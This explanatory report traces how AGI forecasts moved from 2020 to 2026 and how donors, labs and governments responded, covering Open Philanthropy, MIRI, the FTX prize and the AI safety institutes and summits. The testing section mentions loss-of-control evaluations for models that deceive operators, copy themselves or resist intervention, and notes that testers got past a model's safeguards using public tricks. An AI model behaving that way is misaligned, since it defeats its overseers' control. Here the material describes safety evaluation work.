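# What changed because people came to expect AGI sooner: investment, government policy and the AI safety field

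## AGI forecasts and how they enter decisions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at about human level or better. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was that AGI would arrive around 2070. By November 2026 one well-known group of forecasters gave roughly even odds that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Over the same years investors, governments, safety researchers, donors and people choosing careers changed what they did. Some of those changes resulted from beliefs about the future, and others from AI models that already worked better and earned more money. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the forecasts were and how a forecast can change a decision.

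### Definitions

In AGI forecasting, a timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date when AGI or transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI that changes living standards or human survival prospects on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. People with short timelines now put substantial probability on arrival within a few years, but the meaning of "short" has changed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on catastrophic risk, cites the policy analyst Helen Toner's point that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years, which is what many defenders of long timelines now expect.

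AGI has many definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, describes eight related concepts in use. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a higher bar with "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning systems better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

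The choice of milestone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for "full automation of labor" in the same survey was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain part of such gaps by separating three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Companies and other users then put it to work. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Factory electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across US manufacturing, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

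### What a median forecast says

A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI has arrived. It doesn't show how the probability is spread around that date. Ord's Forethought essay, from March 2026, works through the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then 2030. The mode, or single most likely year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance of arrival between 2027 and some point after 2050, a much wider range than the three to five years that someone who hears "four years" will probably picture.

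Confusing the mode with the median has caused public misunderstanding of forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers exaggerated the change when the group published new forecasts, because they compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

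Giving probabilities for several dates avoids some of this. Ryan Greenblatt does so for AI that can fully automate AI research in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance at about 25 percent by the start of 2029 and 50 percent by the start of 2033. Later that year, Greenblatt lowered the 2029 figure to about 15 percent. Someone planning for a deadline can use probabilities like these directly.

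### How the forecasts moved, 2020 to 2026

The longest public series of forecasts comes from a Metaculus question that Matthew Barnett opened in August 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett 2020). About 1,800 forecasters had answered it by October 2025. Sarma and colleagues judge its criteria for "general AI" easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, so its dates are probably earlier than forecasts using those definitions would be. Metaculus also has a still easier question about "weakly general" AI, whose median in October 2025 was August 2027, six years before the median for Barnett's question. News stories that quote "the Metaculus forecast" could mean either question, so readers need to check which.

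The table compares that series with the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland. The Metaculus dates for 2020 come from Sarma and colleagues. The later Metaculus dates come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The other two columns come from the AI Futures Project.

| When the forecast was made | Metaculus, general AI | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
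|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 2050 early in the year, 2030 in November | – |
| 2021 | – | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | – | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | – | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | July 2031 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's early entries are rough. Lifland inferred the 2050 figure from a 40 percent chance by 2040, and the November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which may not come at the same time as AGI. The apparent 20-year jump within 2020 therefore compares answers to two different questions. Lifland's column is steadier and moves in the same direction.

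The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved more than two years later between January 2025 and January 2026. The median first moved earlier, to April 2030 in February 2025, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. By mid-October, the median was October 2033. Wiblin places the change of mood in the second half of the year. This report later uses the reversal to test whether beliefs or capabilities drove behavior.

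Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. A copy of Barnett's question on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, had a median of September 2032 in mid-March. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares researchers who had published at least two precise forecasts. All of those who revised a forecast between January and April moved it earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July, Wiblin (2026) reported a personal shift of about one year in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their own forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as only slightly shorter than before.

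Forecast dates moved sharply earlier on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They mean, roughly, an AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the world's best human team and have no AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The update also put 35 to 65 percent on Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Its largest single piece of evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors, but thought these very unlikely to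 overturn the main conclusion. The update can't be added as another row in the table because its main milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, differs from the AGI that the two columns track.

### Finishing in time

Sarma and colleagues describe a forecast as one input to a decision, alongside values, feasible options, constraints and tolerance for risk. Two people who accept the same timeline can reasonably do different things. A timeline affects their decisions most directly through the time a project needs before it produces benefits.

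Suppose a project is worth something only if it finishes before AGI arrives, and that AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived yet. The chance of getting through one year without AGI is 1 − *h*, so the chance that an *n*-year project finishes first is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For an eight-year project, that is (1 − *h*)⁸.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait for AGI | Two-year project finishes first | Eight-year project finishes first | How many times more valuable the eight-year project must be |
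|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 96% | 85% | 1.13 |
| 5% | 14 years | 90% | 66% | 1.36 |
| 15% | 4 years | 72% | 27% | 2.65 |

The last column divides the two-year project's chance by the eight-year project's chance, which shows how many times as good the longer project must be to break even. At 2 percent a year, AGI barely affects the choice, because a doctorate or a new research field needs to be only 13 percent better than the quick alternative. At 15 percent, the longer project must be more than two and a half times as good.

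Some long projects are still worth doing despite the chance that transformative AI arrives before they pay off. Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI coming sooner, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. Ord adds that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a plan that takes five to ten years to pay off would remain the best one about half the time. This is a guess, and it depends on Ord's fairly long timeline. Someone who accepts the November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project's forecasters would put the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving at something like 30 to 60 percent through 2027. If a rate like that continued, few five-year projects would pay off in time.

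The formula simplifies in two ways. It treats work finished after AGI as worthless, although a trained researcher or a good institution may still be useful then. If half of the value survives, the eight-year project at 15 percent keeps 64 percent of its value instead of 27. The formula also holds the yearly chance of AGI constant, which hardly any forecaster believes. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, as Forethought divides it by US presidential terms, gives a 28 percent chance of AGI before January 2029, 35 percent in the next term, 13 percent in the one after, and 24 percent later than that. A constant yearly chance with the same four-year median would give about 39 percent before January 2029 and only 15 percent after January 2037. A rational plan has to use the whole distribution, because a project due in early 2037 has a 24 percent chance of finishing before AGI under Kokotajlo's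 distribution but 15 percent under a constant yearly chance, even though the medians are identical.

### Acting late and keeping options open

For governments and companies, the more pressing question is often when to make a preparation that must be in place before AGI arrives. Suppose the preparation costs 1 unit, prevents a loss of 10 units if it is ready in time, and does nothing if AGI comes first. A government is considering waiting three years. If the yearly chance of AGI is 2 percent, the probability that it arrives during the wait is about 6 percent, so waiting has an expected loss of 0.6 units, less than the cost of preparing. If the yearly chance is 15 percent, the probability is about 39 percent and the expected loss is 3.9 units. The higher forecast therefore justifies preparing now, even though it still puts the chance of AGI within three years below half.

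Ord compares an official who picks the most convenient credible timeline to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners already avoid this mistake in their own field by preparing for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Acting early also has drawbacks, because money goes to the wrong things and people who named a year lose credibility when it passes without AGI. Forecasts may also affect when AGI arrives by drawing money and talent into AI.

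How to divide effort between early and late arrival depends on the probability of each and on leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AGI arrives at that time. A scenario with a 20 percent probability can justify half of a budget if a dollar does four times as much good there. Ord thinks governments should hedge more against early arrival for this kind of reason. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone past hedging and started betting on early arrival.

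Waiting to commit also has value when nobody knows which timeline is right. Suppose the eight-year project in the table is worth twice as much as the two-year one if both finish in time. The eight-year project is then the better choice if the rate is 2 percent and the worse choice if it is 15 percent. A donor who thinks the two rates are equally likely and must choose today should pick the eight-year project, which has an expected value of 1.12, counting a completed two-year project as 1. If the donor could learn the true rate first, at no cost and without delay, the expected value would be 1.21. Waiting for the information could therefore add at most about 8 percent here.

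In practice the information may come too late. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which signs would prompt a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks unaided or automating more than half of AI research. Ord doubts that the uncertainty will be resolved before the events themselves, when only crude responses will remain. Events in 2026 give some support to both views. METR's estimate was a usable signal, but in August even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4 percent. A funder or ministry that takes a year to change its plans could not have kept up.

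## 2020 to 2022: donors, founders and researchers who acted before ChatGPT

In the years just before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, language models impressed researchers but earned little money, and most people had never used one. Few people rearranged their careers or budgets around AGI then, and those who did were acting mostly on expectation. Most of them already worried about the risks of advanced AI.

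### Anthropic

A group led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps beginning within a decade, and wasn't confident that this would go well. Dario Amodei told *Fortune* the same year that building GPT-2 and GPT-3 had convinced the group that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale alone would not make them safe.

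Both explanations date from after ChatGPT's release and may make the founders' thinking seem clearer than it was at the time. When Anthropic announced its first $124 million of investment in May 2021, it described research on making large AI systems more reliable and easier to steer, and gave no date for AGI. The founders' belief that safety research needs the most capable models could also have led them to start a company even if they had expected AGI later, though with less hurry.

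Much of Anthropic's early money came from people with a prior interest in AI risk, at a time when the company had no product on sale. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who had funded AI safety for years, led the first round. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022. A later section covers whether adding a competitor also sped up the field.

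### Timelines in Open Philanthropy's planning

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, studied AI timelines to decide what to fund. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk, wrote in *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* (Cold Takes) that it had produced a series of technical reports to inform its "longtermist grantmaking", meaning grants intended to improve the long-run future.

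The best known of these was a draft that Ajeya Cotra, an analyst there, posted in September 2020. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. One hypothesis was a model about as large as the human brain, trained on short tasks. With 2020 algorithms, this needed around 10³¹ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. By Cotra's estimate a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world's economic output that year. Cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would make training affordable over time. Cotra's other hypotheses had median requirements from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Weighting all the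 hypotheses together gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's model came close in predicting developers' willingness to spend and the price of computation, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the real figure was about 200 percent.

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in February 2021, Cotra disagreed with Kokotajlo's suggestion that moving everyone's median forecast from 2050 to 2032 might barely change what they worked on. Cotra said the shift would change Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that many people early in their careers should change their plans substantially. Open Philanthropy was also running projects that could have persuaded it of much shorter timelines.

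People still dispute how far the 2050 median determined Open Philanthropy's funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had sought Open Philanthropy's support, claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) that long timelines and low estimates of catastrophic risk had controlled funding before ChatGPT. He asked insiders to prove otherwise. Karnofsky answered that a 10 to 50 percent chance of AGI by 2036 had been "plenty to motivate urgent action". He said that between 2016 and 2022 he regularly asked what Open Philanthropy should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away.

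Recollections from an interested party are weak evidence, but Karnofsky had written something similar in 2016. He put the chance of AGI within 20 years above 10 percent and called this belief important to ranking AI risk as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to. Another participant in the thread, who had worked at a research center funded by Open Philanthropy, thought shorter timelines would hardly have changed Open Philanthropy's technical grants. Grantmakers already focused on scenarios where AGI arrived early, because they thought they had more leverage in them, so a median estimate of 2050 is a poor guide to how they would spend.

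Cotra's own change of mind fits this account. In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. The main reason was a new argument about what a transformative system must be able to do. Cotra had assumed it must do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Cotra ranked surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks much lower among the reasons.

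The practical consequences were modest. Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy should in theory now move money toward AI risk from areas such as biological risk, but it already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the staff to find and assess grants. Cotra expected the largest effect to be talking about urgency in a "more forceful and less sheepish" way when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. Cotra was also considering a strategy of using fairly limited AI systems to make rapid progress on alignment in the months before more dangerous systems arrived.

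Staffing did limit Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Cotra began making grants only in November 2022, and later said she had been the only person there who focused mainly on funding technical research. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) made a rough count from the organization's grants database and found that this funding peaked in 2022 and then fell, although forecasters were expecting AGI sooner.

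### MIRI's despair

MIRI, based in Berkeley, California, had worked on alignment since long before language models. In a 2024 account of its strategy, MIRI said its leaders had concluded in December 2020 that the research push they began in 2017 had "largely failed". On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was an April Fool's joke and MIRI had not adopted such a strategy, but Yudkowsky was serious about the argument.

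*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, summarizes the post's argument: humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work, so people should try to maximize the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent counts for about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 percent, because each roughly doubles the odds. Small improvements are therefore worth working for even when failure is almost certain. The reply accepts the goal for the sake of argument but criticizes the framing as demotivating.

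The post's conclusion rests on the difficulty of alignment, though people often remember it as a sign of shortening timelines. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 and saw no way to solve alignment could have written much the same thing. MIRI did not begin to change its strategy until 2023.

### The Future Fund's prize

Some people with short timelines kept quiet about them. One contributor to Yudkowsky's thread remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy who took early AGI seriously. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

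Nick Beckstead led the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that Bankman-Fried's company financed. In September 2022 he published his own probabilities for AGI, which he presented as fair betting odds, and offered large sums to anyone who could change them. He wrote that being wrong could mean misallocating "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)", and thought it quite possible that the fund's interest in AI was "a misguided sideshow".

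| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Moving it this far won $500,000 | Moving it this far won $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | down to 10% or up to 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | down to 30% | – |
| Loss of control of AGI causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | down to 7% or up to 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

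Beckstead used "AGI" to mean AI that could transform the economy as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less would.

The thresholds were demanding but attainable. Going from 20 to 45 percent multiplies the odds by 3.3, so an entrant needed evidence about 3.3 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2043 as in one where it doesn't. Going down to 10 percent required evidence that favored the opposite conclusion by a factor of 2.25. The $1.5 million prizes for the same question required factors of more than 12 for the upward move and 8 for the downward one. Cotra's 2022 revision for 2036 raised the odds by a factor of three, roughly the same change as the upward move for which the fund offered $500,000.

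Beckstead chose large changes because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. The stated 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043 is about 1 percent a year if spread evenly, and 45 percent would be about 3 percent a year. Even at the higher rate, an eight-year project would have had almost an 80 percent chance of finishing before AGI. A higher estimate would therefore have affected the share of the fund's giving that went to AI more than how quickly its grantees had to finish.

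The fund also offered a smaller prize of $200,000, which an analysis could win by becoming the standard reference on one of the questions or the standard critique of the fund's position, even if it did not move any number past a threshold. The fund guaranteed $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to at least three more, a total of at least $195,000.

The obvious weakness was that the judges would be assessing challenges to their own beliefs. To address this, Beckstead added a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with strong records on short-term predictions) chosen by the company Good Judgment. They could award $200,000 or more to an entrant they thought the fund had wrongly denied one of the largest prizes, but they could not change how the fund spent the rest of its money.

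The contest was announced on September 23, 2022 (EA Forum, *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, 2022) and was due to close on December 23, but FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note that payment was now very unlikely. Nobody learned whether a good argument about AGI dates would have redirected the money. The collapse also removed a major source of safety funding for reasons unrelated to AI, so a fall in safety grants after 2022 can't be read as a loss of belief that AGI would come soon.

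Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest in 2023 with much the same questions, including the chance of AGI by 2043, but with $225,000 for six winners. Yudkowsky complained in a thread that all the money had gone to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk, which he thought was predictable from a funder that wanted to look open-minded. Open Philanthropy had said when announcing the winners that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The list of winners is therefore a poor guide to what the judges believed, and an even poorer one to what they funded.

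### Large companies and governments

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI said the money would help it build AGI, but emails that became public in a US antitrust case in 2024 suggest that Microsoft invested because it feared falling behind Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he was "very, very worried" about how far the company trailed Google in training AI models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the message to explain why he wanted the deal. Microsoft could therefore have made the investment without any view on when AGI would arrive.

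Governments mostly regulated AI that already existed. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted systems by their use, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The British government said in its National AI Strategy that September that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but it didn't estimate when AGI might arrive.

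Skilled forecasters outside the AI safety field also expected much less spending on training runs. According to a comment in Yudkowsky's thread, superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra had projected a $1 billion run by 2025. The same commenter reports that some of Open Philanthropy's advisers earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would progress faster than most investors expected.

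### Belief without revenue

These years offer some of the clearest evidence that beliefs about AGI can change behavior, because commercial success can't explain what people did. In early 2021, Cotra observed that AI wasn't generating much annual revenue, and saw this as a reason to doubt that AGI would arrive very early. Better models did play a part, as GPT-3 appeared in June 2020 and helped persuade Anthropic's founders. But the early actors interpreted GPT-3 differently from executives at large companies, who could read about it too but rarely reorganized anything around AGI.

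These donors, founders and researchers were also few, and they knew and funded one another. Cotra acknowledged that short timelines were popular in a social circle whose members had staked their careers on AI risk. Many had held such views for years. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes a 2017 exercise in which eight colleagues each drew a probability curve for AGI. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034, 16 years earlier than the median Cotra published three years later. People like these were working on AI risk before the public forecasts moved, so their choices between 2020 and 2022 can't show how someone without that history would respond to the same news.

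## 2023 onward: summits and government AI safety institutes

In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, the British government announced a taskforce to help the country build and use large AI models. By November it had turned the taskforce into the first state-run institute for testing advanced AI, and the United States had announced one too. Over those months, the reasons ministers gave shifted from economic growth toward safety. When they discussed timing, they usually meant models due within a year or so, and they avoided giving a date for AGI.

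### Three public warnings

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They gave no date for AGI and based their case on existing systems, which they thought were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". They also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, public money for safety research and oversight of large pools of computing power. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but no leading lab announced a pause.

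Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who signed the letter, published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the *Financial Times* on April 13 (Hogarth, 2023). He described asking an AI researcher at a London dinner how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher answered. Hogarth added that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that develops on its own and can transform the world around it, and he thought it exceptionally hard to predict when anyone would build one. His case for slowing down therefore depended less on a date than on how little preparation he saw. In 2021 he had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main AGI labs.

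On May 30, 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton had recently said that he now expected AGI sooner, conceivably in less than five years. But the statement gives no date for AGI, so someone who expected it in 2060 could also have signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said it was "not too early" to set up institutions.

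### From adoption to safety

UK ministers had announced the taskforce on March 13 in a foreign and security policy paper, so none of these documents can be the reason it exists. In an April 24 press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they justified its budget by the economic benefits AI could bring. They wanted national control over an important technology, better public services and faster adoption, and cited research suggesting that wide use of such models could triple the growth rate of productivity. Safety mattered in this plan largely because people and businesses would not adopt systems they distrusted.

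Matt Clifford, who advised Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, on setting up the taskforce, came closest to giving an official short timeline. After his television interview in June, The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years. Clifford was more guarded in the interview than the coverage suggested, placing AI surpassing human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum", according to Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser*. He said that people could already use AI to design biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. He later said that the two-year headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

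Hogarth's appointment as chair had a more lasting effect. The UK government announced it on June 18 in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and made safety research a key focus for the months before an international summit in the autumn. Leading AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

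He hired from the community that had worried about AGI before ChatGPT. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported in September, when it took that name, that its researchers had worked at organisations including DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Its advisory board included Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. ARC Evals, the group now called METR, agreed to help assess risks "just beyond the frontier". Although ministers had not adopted an AGI forecast, the expectation that AGI would come soon could thus reach government through the people it employed.

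When Hogarth arrived, the responsible department had one researcher with frontier AI experience, totaling three years. Eleven weeks later the team had 50 years of combined experience, and by October 30 it had 150, according to Hogarth (2023). The team grew quickly, but these totals exaggerate how much, since a few senior people can have 50 years of experience between them.

While in office, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he would call language models "underhyped" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Developers had increased the computing power behind a model 100-million-fold in ten years, or about 6.3 times a year. He thought they might increase it another million-fold over the next decade, about four times a year, and expected "breathtaking" capabilities to follow.

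### Bletchley and the first institutes

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on October 26, 2023, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted the extinction statement, called losing control of AI the most unlikely and extreme of the dangers, and told the public not to lose sleep over it "right now". He noted that some experts thought it would never happen, but argued that leaders should act anyway because the consequences would be so serious and the developers themselves were warning about them. This argument for preparing against an unlikely danger applies whether timelines are long or short. Officials did look ahead as far as 2030 in the scenarios in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a paper by the government's science office, GO-Science, though its cover pages carry a warning that it is not government policy.

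The summit took place on November 1 and 2 at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention AGI, but they cited the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" and accelerating investment as reasons for urgency.

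In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said the institute would try to have its tests ready for the next generation of models "before they are deployed next year". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). ChatGPT had startled officials, and they expected other models to do so again soon. They gave the institute the mission of minimizing surprise from rapid and unexpected advances.

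The American institute had a broader rationale. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on November 1, 2023 (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*), two days after President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report safety tests on models above a compute threshold. She wanted AI safety to cover harms to individuals as well as AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks, which she accepted could endanger humanity. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly patient from his health plan, she asked, is that not "existential for him"? The institute, part of the Commerce Department (Bloomberg, *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech*, 2023), would write standards for testing models.

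### How an institute tests a model

An institute tests an unreleased model with the developer's permission. Its researchers get access, often for a few weeks before release, and the developer may switch off some safeguards so the researchers can measure what the model can do without them. They give the model tasks, compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts, and try to break the remaining safeguards. They report the results to the developer and to ministers, share some with partner governments, and publish some.

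In the institute's founding paper, British officials planned four groups of tests. The first three would measure whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, make weapons or spread disinformation; whether it causes social harms such as bias or loss of privacy; and how easily attackers can get past its safeguards. Some of the weapons tests need a government, because they draw on secret knowledge that companies can't have. The fourth group, on loss of control, would test whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself, adapt to human attempts to intervene, or help create more powerful systems. Worries about AGI shaped these tests more clearly than the others, because models in 2023 were not capable enough to escape human control.

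In their first major joint test, the two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks. The institutes published their results in November, after the model's release.

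The institutes could not have stopped the release. The UK government had said that its institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The institute also had no legal right to see a model, and companies were slow to provide the access they had promised. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let the British institute test models before release. The American institute signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, but these were also voluntary.

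Anyone can download and test models with openly published weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), unlike closed models. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, tested both kinds and found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability that appears inside a company becomes available to everyone.

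The British institute was far better funded than the American one. It inherited the Taskforce's £100 million, and the government promised to maintain its annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade if it could show that it still needed the money. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. The British institute had about 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 by 2025.

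### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish, before the next summit, a framework that set thresholds for severe risk and explained how it would keep its models below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below those thresholds.

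This was a conditional promise to stop, which the pause letter's signatories might have welcomed, and it didn't require agreement on when AGI would arrive. A company that expects dangerous models in 2027 and one that expects them in 2040 can adopt the same threshold. But each company set its own thresholds, judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and faced no penalty for missing the deadline. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published policies.

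Ten countries and the European Union also agreed in Seoul to link their institutes and similar bodies. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and Kenya. China took part in the summits but did not join the network. Members run joint tests and compare methods, because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they prompt it differently or give it different tools.

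The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, whereas the first had been the AI Safety Summit. France wanted to discuss investment, jobs and public benefit. JD Vance, the US vice president, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States declined to sign the closing statement. Britain also declined, but its officials complained that the statement didn't adequately address national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity and wrote that AI systems comparable to a country of geniuses might exist by 2026 or 2027.

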